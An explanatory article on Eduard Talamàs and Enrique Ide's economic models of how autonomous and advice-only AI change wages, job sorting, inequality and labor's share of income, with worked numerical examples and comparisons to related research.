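# Eduard Talamàs's models of how AI affects wages and labor-income inequality

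## How the model sets wages before AI arrives

Eduard Talamàs is an associate professor of economics at IESE Business School in Barcelona. He and his IESE colleague Enrique Ide have built mathematical models of who earns more and who earns less once AI can do knowledge work, and how much of total output still goes to people as wages. Ide and Talamàs (2025) set out the main model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, which they first circulated in December 2023 and the *Journal of Political Economy* published in December 2025. Two further papers build on it. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (*Journal of Monetary Economics*, 2026) covers work that crosses borders, and *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised July 2026) covers AI that is better than people at some things and worse at others.

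Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) argues that firms have layers because layers save the time of people who know a lot. Ide and Talamàs add AI to a later version of that theory, so most of their conclusions about AI depend on how the theory sets wages without it.

### Why firms pass problems upward

Much of what an experienced lawyer or engineer knows is tacit, meaning that she can use it but cannot write it down as rules for somebody else to follow. As a result, whoever assigns work cannot tell in advance who can solve a new problem. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs explicitly assume that people learn whether they can solve a problem only by trying.

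If experts tried every problem first, they would spend most of their day on problems a beginner could have solved. So firms have less knowledgeable workers try problems first and pass up only the ones they can't solve. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, as saying in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

In Garicano's original theory, people start out identical and choose what to learn. Ide and Talamàs instead give each person a fixed amount of knowledge, as *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) and *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge* (Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo, 2014) did before them. Fixed knowledge makes the model much easier to solve. It also means that nobody in the model can respond to AI by retraining, so the results on who gains and who loses don't account for retraining.

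### The parts of the model

Every person has one unit of time and some knowledge, *z*, a number between 0 and 1. Someone who takes on a production opportunity, such as a client's request, spends her whole unit of time on it and runs into one problem. The problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and she solves it if her knowledge is at least that high. So *z* is the fraction of problems she can solve alone. A solved problem yields one unit of output and an unsolved one yields nothing. A person with *z* = 0.6 who works alone produces 0.6 units on average and earns 0.6.

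Firms can also organize people in two layers. **Workers** take on the opportunities. **Solvers** take on none, and only handle problems that workers could not solve. Each request for help uses up a part *h* of the solver's unit of time, whether or not the solver turns out to know the answer. This **helping cost** lies between 0 and 1. A worker with knowledge *z* gets stuck on a fraction 1 − *z* of her problems, so she needs *h*(1 − *z*) of a solver's time, and one solver can help

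*n*(*z*) = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. With *h* = 1/2, that is two workers who can solve nothing alone, or four who can solve half their problems. Fractions are allowed: a **team size** of 3.5 stands for seven workers sharing two solvers.

Firms are identical, anyone can start one, and they compete for people until profits are zero. Ide and Talamàs stop at two layers for simplicity. Since the solver in a team knows more than her workers, an opportunity succeeds whenever the problem is within the solver's reach. A solver with knowledge *s* and a team of *n*(*z*) workers therefore produces *n*(*z*) × *s*, and zero profit means that wages use up all of it:

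*n*(*z*) × *s* = *n*(*z*) × *w*(*z*) + *w*(*s*),

where *w* is the wage that goes with each level of knowledge. Before AI, then, the **labor share** (total wages divided by total output) is 100%. There is no other owner to pay.

This arrangement beats working alone because it saves the solver time, even though the problems that reach her are harder than average. A solver with knowledge 0.85 whose workers have knowledge 0.19 can solve about 81% of the problems they send her, compared with 85% of problems no one has tried yet. But with *h* = 1/2 she gets through two requests in the time that one opportunity of her own would take, so she solves about 1.63 problems instead of 0.85. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs point out that the whole gain from hierarchy in the earlier model comes from this time saving.

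### What a little more knowledge earns

The **returns to knowledge** are the slope of the wage schedule, meaning how much the wage rises with a small increase in knowledge. They differ sharply between the two jobs.

A worker who learns a little more asks for help less often. Her team's success rate on each opportunity stays the same, because her solver could already solve the extra problems she now handles herself. Each request she avoids frees *h* units of the solver's time, which is valued at the solver's wage. So the slope of a worker's wage with respect to her knowledge is *h* × *w*(*s*), where *s* is her solver's knowledge.

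This slope is always below one. The zero-profit equation implies that it equals (*s* − *w*(*z*)) / (1 − *z*). A solver's knowledge *s* cannot exceed 1, and a worker in a team earns a wage *w*(*z*) above the *z* she could make alone, so the numerator is smaller than the denominator.

A solver who learns more can apply that knowledge to the problems of her entire team. The slope of her wage with respect to knowledge is therefore the number of workers she helps, which is at least 1/*h* and so above one. The slope is exactly one for someone working alone, since her output equals her knowledge.

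Better workers are matched with better solvers, which economists call positive assortative matching. Suppose two solvers have knowledge 1.0 and 0.8, and two groups of workers have knowledge 0.5 and 0. With *h* = 1/2, a solver can help four workers from the first group or two from the second. If the better solver helps the four better workers and the other solver helps the remaining two, output is 4 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6. If the solvers switch teams, the same six workers produce 2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.2. A better solver adds more output to a larger team, and better workers form larger teams because they need less help. Competition leads firms to the first arrangement because it produces more.

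Matching also makes the wage schedule convex, meaning it gets steeper as knowledge rises. More knowledgeable workers save the time of better-paid solvers, so each extra bit of their knowledge is worth more. The same is true of more knowledgeable solvers, because they have larger teams. The schedule has a kink between the most knowledgeable worker and the least knowledgeable solver, where its slope jumps.

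### A worked case

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with people spread evenly over all levels of knowledge and *h* = 1/2, and they graph the resulting wages. The wage figures below are new calculations using the exact solution that Antràs and colleagues derived for evenly spread knowledge.

The first step is to find who does which job. Call the dividing line *z*\*: people below it are workers and people above it are solvers. Workers with knowledge between 0 and *z* together need *h*(*z* − *z*²/2) of solver time. The solvers just above the dividing line supply it, because the least knowledgeable workers go with the least knowledgeable solvers. So a worker with knowledge *z* has a solver with knowledge

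*m*(*z*) = *z*\* + *h*(*z* − *z*²/2).

The best worker, at *z*\*, must be matched with the best solver, at 1. Substituting these values and *h* = 1/2 gives *z*\*² − 6*z*\* + 4 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is *z*\* = 3 − √5, or about 0.764, so roughly three in four people are workers.

The second step is to find wages. The slope formula gives the shape of the workers' wage schedule but not its height. To find the height, we use the fact that the person at the dividing line must earn the same in either job, since otherwise everyone near the line would choose the better-paid one. Workers' wages are then *w*(*z*) ≈ 0.357 + 0.407*z* + 0.25*z*², and the zero-profit equation gives solvers' wages.

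| Knowledge | Job | Knowledge of the other layer | Team size | Wage | Returns to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worker | 0.764 | 2.0 | 0.357 | 0.41 |
| 0.425 | Worker | 0.931 | 3.5 | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| 0.85 | Solver | 0.190 | 2.5 | 1.004 | 2.47 |
| 1 | Solver | 0.764 | 8.5 | 1.578 | 8.47 |

At the dividing line, the wage is about 0.814 and the returns to knowledge jump from 0.79 to 2. The most knowledgeable person earns 4.4 times as much as the least knowledgeable. Knowledge levels are spread evenly, a choice Antràs and colleagues made partly so that any skew in wages would have to come from the way people team up.

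Everybody in this example earns more than she would alone. Even the person who can solve nothing gains, because she saves a solver the time of taking on opportunities. The gain is largest at the two ends (0.357 at the bottom, 0.578 at the top) and only about 0.05 at the dividing line. Output per person is about 0.69, compared with 0.5 if everyone worked alone. Fuchs and colleagues explain that teams do best when they combine very knowledgeable people with people who know little, and that those in the middle add least. If helping is costly enough, those in the middle work alone. With evenly spread knowledge, this happens once *h* passes 3/4. Ide and Talamàs concentrate on helping costs below that point, so nobody works alone before AI arrives.

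The value *h* = 1/2 is an illustration, not an estimate from data, and the wages are sensitive to it. If *h* falls to 1/4, perhaps because of better communication tools, each solver can help twice as many workers of a given quality. The dividing line then moves up to 0.877, the lowest wage rises to about 0.64 and the highest to about 1.82. The numbers in the table are therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism rather than a forecast of actual wages.

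### Adding AI agents

Ide and Talamàs model AI as software that every firm can use for free but that needs computing power, or **compute**, to run. They measure compute so that one unit runs one AI agent and equals one person's time. Every AI agent has the same knowledge, *z*_AI, which is below 1 in the main analysis, so it can't solve every problem. **Autonomous AI** can do anything a person with that knowledge could do. It can take on opportunities alone, serve as a worker in a team (a co-worker), or give advice as a solver. **Non-autonomous AI** can only give advice, as a co-pilot.

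The model includes people with every level of knowledge but only one AI, on the grounds that compute is not tied to any particular AI system. A person can work only with her own tacit knowledge, while a chip can run any system, and whoever rents it has every reason to run the best one. An online appendix allows several systems to compete. If all need similar amounts of compute, only the most capable stays in use, but weaker systems can stay in use if they need far less. The single AI is therefore a reasoned simplification that leaves out the small, cheap models developers sell alongside their large ones.

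The other big assumption Ide and Talamàs make is **abundant compute**, meaning that machine time is so plentiful relative to human time that people, not machines, limit how many human–AI teams can form. The amount required is moderate in the worked example. One person can help at most *n*(*z*_AI) AI workers, so anything above 3.5 units of compute per person is enough when *z*_AI = 0.425, and anything above 13.3 is enough when *z*_AI = 0.85. Some AI agents then have no human to team up with, which later determines what the owners of compute can charge.

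Abundant compute is not necessarily cheap. In IESE's *Is AI already transforming the economy?* (2026), Talamàs names the cost of training and running AI as an open problem, because that cost is growing faster than the economic value AI generates. Compute is also scarce relative to the work available. The model assumes there are always more production opportunities than people and machines can take on, which rules out unemployment.

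AI's effect on wages depends on which side of the pre-AI dividing line it falls. **Basic AI** has the knowledge of someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and **advanced AI** has the knowledge of someone who was a solver. With the line at 0.764, a system with *z*_AI = 0.425 is basic and one with *z*_AI = 0.85 is advanced. The labels depend on the economy, so the same 0.85 system is basic where *h* is 1/4 and the line is at 0.877.

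## Who gains and who loses when AI joins the hierarchy

AI can lower the returns to knowledge and still widen the gap between the highest and lowest wages. The returns to knowledge are the slope of the wage schedule, or how much a worker's wage rises with extra knowledge. In the worked case with *h* = 1/2, basic autonomous AI (*z*_AI = 0.425) cuts the slope at the very top of the schedule from 8.5 to 3.5. But the highest wage rises from 1.58 to 2.00, and the lowest falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

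### What an AI agent costs

Because compute is abundant, some autonomous AI agents have to work alone. Each produces *z*_AI on average, and competition between firms pushes the rent on its compute up to that amount. Units of compute are interchangeable, so owners charge *z*_AI to every firm, including those that team AI with people.

The zero-profit condition then gives the wages in those teams. Suppose one AI solver helps human workers with knowledge *z*. The team produces *n*(*z*) × *z*_AI and pays *z*_AI in rent, which leaves each worker

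*w*(*z*) = *z*_AI × (1 − 1/*n*(*z*)).

The subtracted part is the worker's share of the AI solver's rent. It shrinks as she learns more because she asks for help less often.

Now suppose a person with knowledge *z* supervises AI workers. With her help, each of them succeeds on a fraction *z* of its opportunities and costs *z*_AI to rent. She keeps the difference on every one of them:

*w*(*z*) = *n*(*z*_AI) × (*z* − *z*_AI).

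Firms never put AI in both layers, since an AI solver could not solve anything that had defeated an AI worker.

Someone whose knowledge equals *z*_AI always loses. AI is a perfect substitute for her, so she earns what AI earns, *z*_AI, which is also what she could make alone. Before AI she earned more than that, as everyone did when helping costs were low. Her wage falls from 0.575 to 0.425 in the basic case and from 1.004 to 0.85 in the advanced case, the largest absolute loss in each. Ide and Talamàs prove that any winners are at the two ends of the knowledge distribution. The losers are in between or, if AI is weak, include everyone below the winners at the top.

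### Who moves to which job

Basic AI pushes people out of routine work and into problem solving. It makes workers cheap and plentiful, which raises the demand for solvers, and the most knowledgeable former workers become solvers. In the example, everyone with knowledge below 0.764 was a worker before AI. After AI with *z*_AI = 0.425 arrives, only people below 0.425 remain workers. People between 0.425 and about 0.53 work alone, those between about 0.53 and 0.70 help human workers, and everyone above 0.70 supervises AI.

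The move up does not always bring a raise. The new solvers with knowledge below about 0.61 earn less than they did as workers.

Advanced AI has the opposite effect. It makes solvers cheap, so the least knowledgeable former solvers go back to routine work. With *z*_AI = 0.85, everyone with knowledge below 0.85 is a worker. AI helps the workers below about 0.35, people between 0.85 and 0.95 help the other workers, and only the top 5% supervise AI.

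These moves change the quality of the help workers get. With basic AI, everyone who remains a worker gets a less knowledgeable solver than before, because the best solvers have left to supervise AI and the newly promoted ones know less. Seven in ten people in the basic case never work with AI, but it still changes their wages because some of their colleagues leave to work with it. With advanced AI, help improves for people below 0.19 and gets worse for everyone else who was already a worker.

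Ide and Talamàs cite as anecdotal support a 2024 study of investment banking by Beane and Anthony, in which junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. They also cite a 2022 survey of merger lawyers by the legal-technology company Litera as evidence that AI frees junior lawyers for more complex work. A 2026 ShanghaiTech University discussion paper by Yang, Chen and Jiang, *当 AI 越来越聪明* ("As AI gets smarter and smarter"), cites the same survey as evidence that junior lawyers are losing their chances to practice. Both readings could be true, but the survey supports each only weakly.

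### The match effect and the share effect

Ide and Talamàs split the change in a person's wage into a **match effect**, which comes from working with someone more or less knowledgeable than before, and a **share effect**, which comes from keeping a larger or smaller part of what the team produces.

Basic AI lowers the wage of a person who can solve nothing alone from 0.357 to 0.267. Before AI, her solver had knowledge 0.764, so she produced 0.764 on average and kept 47% of it. With basic AI, her solver's knowledge is only 0.533, and she keeps 50% of the smaller output. Her share rises because her solver has become cheaper. The least knowledgeable solvers used to earn more than they could make alone, and after AI they earn only what they could make alone.

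Whether she gains therefore depends on how good AI is. When *h* = 1/2, her wage after AI is always half of her solver's knowledge, so she earns more than before only if that knowledge is above about 0.714. When *z*_AI is below 2/3, firms don't use AI as a solver, and the person who helps her knows too little for her to gain. Above 2/3, AI helps her, and she gains once *z*_AI passes about 0.714.

An AI system at that threshold is still basic, because it falls below the pre-AI dividing line of 0.764. It gives her slightly worse help than her old human solver did, but its lower price makes up for the difference. Ide and Talamàs prove that such a threshold always exists within the range of basic AI. Once AI is advanced, the match effect and the share effect both benefit her.

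At the other end, the most knowledgeable person always gains, provided that helping costs are low enough for everyone to work in teams before AI and that *z*_AI is below 1. Her case in the basic example looks like this:

- Before AI, she helped 8.5 workers with knowledge 0.764. Each succeeded every time with her help and cost 0.814, so she kept 0.186 per worker, or 1.58 in total.
- With AI, she supervises 3.5 agents with knowledge 0.425. Each costs 0.425, so she keeps 0.575 per agent, or 2.00 in total.

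The match effect is negative here because her new workers need more help, so she can supervise fewer of them, but the share effect outweighs it. The slope of her wage equals her team size, so it also falls.

The wage formula shows that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers used. At *z* = 1, her wage is *n*(*z*_AI) × (1 − *z*_AI), which equals 1/*h* whatever AI's knowledge. Before AI, she would have earned 1/*h* only if her workers were paid no more than they could produce alone. They were paid more, so she earned less than 1/*h*.

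The most knowledgeable people are sure to gain only if both conditions hold. If helping takes so much time that some people work alone before AI, AI can harm the most knowledgeable. If *z*_AI reaches 1, no one can outperform AI, and the most knowledgeable certainly lose because AI is a perfect substitute for them.

The gain at the bottom depends on there always being more work to take on. Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption in an online appendix, where compute exceeds the available production opportunities. Everyone less knowledgeable than AI is then unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialize in problems that AI can't solve. All of these results also assume a single scale of knowledge for people and AI. *The Turing Valley* drops that assumption, so no one simply has "AI's level" of knowledge.

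### How much inequality rises

The table continues the example, again with new calculations from the model's formulas.

| | Lowest wage (*z* = 0) | Highest wage (*z* = 1) | Highest ÷ lowest | Returns to knowledge at *z* = 0 | Returns to knowledge at *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.357 | 1.58 | 4.4 | 0.41 | 8.5 |
| Autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.425 | 0.267 | 2.00 | 7.5 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| Autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.85 | 0.425 | 2.00 | 4.7 | 0.43 | 13.3 |
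| Non-autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.425 | 0.425 | 1.56 | 3.7 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Non-autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.85 | 0.850 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 0 | 112 |

In slides from November 2025, Ide and Talamàs say that autonomous AI increases labor-income inequality and non-autonomous AI decreases it. The example clearly supports the first claim for basic autonomous AI, where the top 39% of people gain, everyone else loses, and the ratio of the highest wage to the lowest rises from 4.4 to 7.5.

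Whether advanced autonomous AI raises inequality depends on the measure. The difference between the highest and lowest wages widens from 1.22 to 1.58. But the bottom 63% of people gain along with the top 5%, and the losers are mostly people who were well paid before. Someone at the 90th percentile of knowledge earned 2.8 times as much as someone at the 10th percentile before AI, and earns 2.2 times as much after. Even the ratio of the highest wage to the lowest falls below its pre-AI value once *z*_AI passes about 0.905. The claim that advanced autonomous AI raises inequality is therefore safest when it refers to how far the very top wages rise above the rest.

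Yang and colleagues draw a curve in which inequality first rises as AI improves and then falls once AI becomes advanced. They describe the curve as schematic, and the exact solution doesn't support its rising half. In the example, the ratio of the highest wage to the lowest is 12.6 at *z*_AI = 0.2, 7.5 at 0.425 and 4.7 at 0.85. The arrival of a weak autonomous AI causes the largest jump in the ratio, and each later improvement lowers it, because the highest wage stays at 2.00 while the lowest keeps rising with AI's knowledge.

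### AI that can only advise

A non-autonomous AI agent that isn't advising anyone produces nothing, and when compute is abundant, some agents are always idle. Their owners would accept any positive rent, so competition drives the price of compute to zero.

A team with AI as its solver then pays only its workers. Each worker succeeds on a fraction *z*_AI of her opportunities and earns *z*_AI, regardless of her own knowledge. Returns to knowledge in this group are zero because learning more only reduces the number of questions a worker asks AI, and those questions are free. With *z*_AI = 0.85, the group includes everyone with knowledge below about 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of people earn the same wage of 0.85.

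The flat stretch depends on compute being free. If AI advice had a small price, workers who needed less of it would earn slightly more. Ide and Talamàs show that their results still hold when the price is just above zero.

Proposition 6 of their main paper compares the two kinds of AI:

- Firms use non-autonomous AI only if *z*_AI is above the lowest pre-AI wage, which is 0.357 in the example. Otherwise even the least knowledgeable do better with human help.
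- When firms do use it, the least knowledgeable earn more than they would with autonomous AI or with no AI.
- The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, because advice-only AI can't do routine work for them and may compete with them as an adviser.
- Non-autonomous AI also creates losers, and total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

The most knowledgeable people may gain or lose from AI that can only give advice, compared with having no AI. In the example they lose, slightly with basic AI (from 1.58 to 1.56) and heavily with advanced AI (to 1.24). This is because their workers could get good advice from AI for free, so firms have to pay those workers more to keep them in human teams.

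The last row of the table shows that wages can rise steeply with knowledge at the top even when the gap between the highest and lowest wages is small. Returns to knowledge at the very top rise to 112, because the best solver now helps 112 people who rarely need her. But only people with knowledge above 0.98 are solvers, so this steep part of the wage schedule is very short, and the highest wage is only 1.5 times the lowest.

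Workers who know slightly less than AI prefer a human solver because the model limits firms to two layers. They can pass a problem up only once, and AI could rarely solve what they could not. If workers could ask AI first and then a person, at no cost to themselves, everyone below *z*_AI would use it. An advanced non-autonomous AI, which can only give advice, could then also benefit the most knowledgeable, because the workers they help would need less of their time. Ide and Talamàs find that even then, the least knowledgeable are better off under non-autonomous AI and the most knowledgeable under autonomous AI.

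### Restricting AI's autonomy

In this model, a government that allowed AI to advise but not to produce would make wages more equal and lower total output. A majority would favor the restriction if they considered only their wages, since in the example about 61% of people earn more under the non-autonomous version when *z*_AI = 0.425, and about 87% do when *z*_AI = 0.85. Output falls largely because machines stand idle when they could have been producing *z*_AI each, so the loss grows with the amount of compute. Ide and Talamàs leave it to future research to measure how much output a real economy would lose for a given gain in equality.

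Actual rules and products fall between the two extremes. Ide and Talamàs give the example of Harvey, a legal AI tool that automates document review and contract analysis but can't argue a case in court. They suggest reading their results as approximations based on AI's average autonomy across sectors, so actual wages should fall between those predicted for the two extremes.

Yang and colleagues treat the human-oversight duties in the EU's AI Act as a step toward the restricted case. That comparison is loose because a rule that lets AI work under human oversight still permits the teams of AI workers under human solvers that raise pay at the top.

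A country acting alone may also achieve little. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, extend the model to an advanced economy, which has all the compute, and an emerging economy. Firms can form teams across the border. Before AI, the advanced economy specializes in problem solving and the emerging economy in routine work, as when American companies run call centers in India or the Philippines.

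Basic AI reduces the advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving services and can reverse the direction of trade. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) explains that basic AI takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable people in the emerging economy move up into problem solving. More sophisticated AI strengthens the original pattern of trade because it adds to the supply of solvers in the advanced economy, who need more routine workers abroad.

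Restricting AI's autonomy worldwide shifts its benefits toward lower-skilled workers, much as in the one-country model. Ide and Talamàs find that if only the emerging economy bans autonomous AI, the ban does little for that economy's lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people.

The likely reason is that a ban covering only the emerging economy does not make compute free. In the one-country model, advice becomes free only because machines barred from production have no other use. When only the emerging economy has the ban, the machines can still produce in the advanced economy, so their owners have no reason to rent them out as advisers for less than the machines earn there. Lower-skilled workers in the emerging economy then do not get the free advice that would have raised their wages, and the best solvers there lose the chance to supervise AI workers. In slides from May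 2025, Ide and Talamàs conclude that only countries where compute is located can meaningfully regulate autonomy.

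## Total wages and labor's share of income

If the economy in the worked case, where *h* = 1/2, has three units of compute per person, basic autonomous AI (*z*_AI = 0.425) raises total wages from 0.69 to 0.76 per person but lowers labor's share of income from 100% to 37%. The share falls because most of the extra output comes from machines, and the owners of compute collect the rent on them.

### Why total wages rise

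Ide and Talamàs argue that autonomous AI always raises total labor income. After AI arrives, anyone could still recreate the old firms, with the same people in the same teams, and those firms would still produce 0.69 per person. If wages now averaged less than that, whoever did so could pay everyone the new wages and keep a profit. Competition rules out such profits, so total wages cannot fall. They rise because some of the old teams would lose money at the new wages.

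The argument applies only to total wages, so many individuals can still lose. It also does not determine how large the gain is. In the example, total wages rise by about 10% when *z*_AI = 0.425 and by 3% when *z*_AI = 0.85.

More knowledgeable AI can therefore add less to total wages than less knowledgeable AI. In the extreme case, AI can solve no problems but can still take on opportunities and pass the problems to a person. Its compute costs nothing to rent, so everyone supervises two agents and earns twice what they could make alone. Total wages are then 1.00 per person, the highest in the example. As AI improves, its rent rises and supervisors keep less of what their teams produce.

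### How output divides between people and compute

If there are *μ* units of compute per person, each renting for *z*_AI, then

labor share = total wages / (total wages + *μ* × *z*_AI).

Once compute is abundant, any additional machine works alone and changes nobody's wage. More compute therefore raises total income but not total wages, so labor's share falls. With *z*_AI = 0.425, increasing compute from 3 to 30 units per person cuts the labor share from 37% to under 6%, while total wages stay at 0.76. The share tends to zero as compute grows without limit.

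The table shows the case with three units of compute per person. The figures are new calculations from the model's formulas, not results that Ide and Talamàs state.

| | Total wages | Income from compute | Output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.425 | 0.76 | 1.28 | 2.04 | 37% |
| Autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.85 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 3.26 | 22% |
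| Non-autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.425 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Non-autonomous, *z*_AI = 0.85 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 100% |

Three units are enough for compute to be abundant here because only the top 5% of people supervise AI. The 13.3 units mentioned earlier for *z*_AI = 0.85 would be enough even if everyone did. Teams that combine people and AI use about 1.0 unit per person in the basic case and 0.8 in the advanced case. The remaining machines work alone, and their output accounts for much of the fall in the labor share. If that output is excluded, people receive 63% of the rest in the basic case and 52% in the advanced case.

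Non-autonomous AI brings the labor share back to 100% because its compute rents for nothing. Total wages can be higher or lower than with autonomous AI, depending on how good the AI is. They are higher at *z*_AI = 0.85 (0.87 against 0.71) but lower at *z*_AI = 0.425 (0.70 against 0.76). Proposition 6 in the main paper describes the outcome with non-autonomous AI as one that maximizes labor income, but the comparison is only with other arrangements in which AI can only advise, not with autonomous AI.

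A high labor share is thus a poor guide to how well off people are. With advanced non-autonomous AI, output is 0.87 and all of it goes to wages, while with advanced autonomous AI, output is almost four times as large and 22% of it goes to wages. The model also doesn't specify who owns the compute. If everyone owned an equal part of it, the average person in the basic autonomous case would receive 1.28 on top of her wages, but if a few people owned it all, incomes would be very unequal at the same labor share.

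### Two other models with a falling labor share

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches similar conclusions with a different model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work and that compute will keep growing. Nobody can then earn more than the value of the compute needed to do their work. That amount of compute is fixed for each skill, so wages stop growing with output and labor's share of income goes to zero. To illustrate the scale, Restrepo compares the compute needed to do the work of a few billion people, at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second each, with an estimated long-run capacity of 10^54.

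In Ide and Talamàs's model, labor's share of income goes to zero as the stock of machines grows, even though AI can't do everything. People who know more than AI always have problems to solve that AI can't. But their number and their time are limited, so their earnings can't keep up with the growing stock of machines.

Restrepo also proves that total wages stay above their level before AI, with a proof similar to Ide and Talamàs's. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so total competitive wages must be at least as high as before. Restrepo adds that this argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs another scarce input, such as land, people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the rest of the economy for it.

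The average wage equals the labor share times output per hour, so a lower share raises wages if it comes with a large enough rise in output per hour. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor of MIT and the independent researcher B. N. Kausik estimate that the labor share is above the level that would maximize wages in all twelve industrialized countries they study. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share.

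These estimates are less certain than the basic point because they come from fitting an assumed production function to national data, not from observing how automation affected wages. The formula also contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the estimates would change if capital were measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Autor and Kausik limit the result to competitive economies. They expect wages to fall if companies use market power to push down the labor share.

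The Ide and Talamàs model starts with a labor share of 100% because it has no buildings or equipment before AI. This is a simplification. The US labor share was 58.4% in 2019, according to official data, so the direction of the change in the table matters more than its size.

### When work runs out

If compute exceeds production opportunities, those opportunities become the kind of scarce input that would invalidate the argument about total wages. As mentioned earlier, everyone less knowledgeable than autonomous AI is unemployed in this case.

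Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, explains that compute rents for nothing in this case because some machines are idle. Firms compete for the limited opportunities and bid the price of each up to *z*_AI, the amount an idle machine could make from it. A person who knows less than AI then has nothing to offer, because a free machine would do at least as well with any opportunity she took on. The income that used to go to the owners of compute goes to the owners of the opportunities instead.

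Total wages can then fall sharply. Suppose there are 2.5 opportunities and three units of compute per person, with *z*_AI = 0.85 and *h* = 1/2. The 15% of people who know more than AI supervise machines, and everyone else earns nothing. A new calculation from the same formulas gives total wages of 0.15 per person, down from 0.69 before AI, and a labor share below 7%. Recreating the old firms would no longer protect wages, because those firms would now pay 0.85 for each opportunity.

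Garicano doubts that the number of opportunities is fixed, because entrepreneurs can create new ones by turning a vague need into a job that AI can attempt and someone can check. If this costs less than *z*_AI per opportunity, they keep creating opportunities until compute is scarce again. For example, if *z*_AI = 0.85 and the cost is 0.30, an opportunity sells for 0.30 and compute rents for 0.55. Wages then stay positive for everyone. Better AI makes the cost condition easier to meet because it produces more from each opportunity. But Garicano does not estimate the cost, so it is unclear how likely the bad case is.

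Unemployment also requires AI to be autonomous. If every opportunity needs a person at some stage, human time limits output regardless of how much compute there is, and all income goes to labor. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI models had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017. Yet demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs in 2025, because liability and the variety of real cases kept a person involved in each one.

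### When knowledge has more than one dimension

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs measure knowledge in two dimensions, because neither people nor AI know more in every respect. Each problem has a difficulty in both dimensions, and whoever attempts it must know enough in both to solve it. They assume that knowledge doesn't vary among people or among machines, and that AI is stronger in one dimension and people in the other.

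AI attempts each problem first and refers its failures to a person. Each attempt takes one full unit of time, including attempts at referred problems. Ide and Talamàs assume this to remove the time saving that made hierarchies worthwhile in the single-scale model. A person in a team handles one problem, as she would alone, so any gain from the team must come from which problem she handles.

Compute is again abundant, so a machine rents for what it could produce alone and people receive the rest of the output. The wage equals the probability that a person can solve a problem given that AI has failed on it. In an example from the paper's appendix, AI alone solves 40% of problems and a person alone solves 30%. They overlap on 10%, so the person can solve 20% that AI can't. AI refers the 60% of problems it fails on to her, and she can solve a third of those. Her wage is therefore 1/3, slightly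 more than the 0.30 she could earn alone.

The solver gains because of **screening**, AI's effect on the mix of problems that reach her. AI removes some problems she could have solved, which makes the remaining mix harder for her, but it also removes many she would have failed on, which makes the mix easier. In the single-scale model, a less knowledgeable worker can only remove problems that the solver could also have handled, so screening never improves the mix.

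Teams may also gain from **integration**, which means combining AI's knowledge in one dimension with a person's knowledge in the other to solve some problems that neither could solve alone. Integration determines whether better AI can lower wages.

Ide and Talamàs first consider teams that can't integrate knowledge at all. Proposition 1 has two parts:

- If AI improves where it is already strong, wages rise. AI takes over only problems that people would have failed on, so they waste less time.
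- If AI improves where it is weak, wages can go either way. AI takes over some problems that people used to solve and some that nobody could solve. Wages rise if it takes over a larger fraction of the problems nobody could solve.

The effect in the appendix example can be positive or negative. The table gives the fraction of all problems in each group for one of the parameter values the appendix allows.

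| | Both can solve | Only AI | Only the person | Neither | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI improves | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| After, if the wage rises | 0.194 | 0.512 | 0.106 | 0.188 | 0.361 |
| After, if the wage falls | 0.206 | 0.488 | 0.094 | 0.212 | 0.307 |

In the middle row, AI learns to solve 53% of the problems that neither it nor the person could solve before, and 47% of those that only the person could solve. In the bottom row, these figures are 47% and 53%. This fairly small difference in what AI learns is enough to change whether the wage rises or falls.

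With perfect integration, improving AI where it is strong still raises wages, but improving it where it is weak now always lowers them (Proposition 2). The team could already solve every problem that AI newly learns to solve alone, so AI only takes over work in which people were useful. Suppose that, before AI improves, the person and AI together could solve three-quarters of the problems in the "neither" group. The improvement in the middle row would then cut the wage from 0.83 to 0.66 instead of raising it.

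Real teams are presumably somewhere in between, so the effect on wages is a weighted average of the two cases. To suggest that integration is hard, Ide and Talamàs cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that AI tools are bad at making partial progress. One remark about tools that change so quickly is weak evidence. The appendix example also proves only that both outcomes are possible, and the paper doesn't estimate which is more common.

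The paper adds to earlier work on automation by describing a way AI can help workers without giving them anything new to do. Economists usually distinguish automation, where AI takes over problems that needed a person, from augmentation, where AI lets people solve problems they couldn't solve before. Ide and Talamàs point out that AI can also learn to solve a problem that no person could solve, so people no longer lose time on it. Something similar can happen if people try problems first and AI gets the ones they fail to solve. The gain goes to workers only while human time is scarcer than compute; if compute is scarcer, it goes to the owners of machines.

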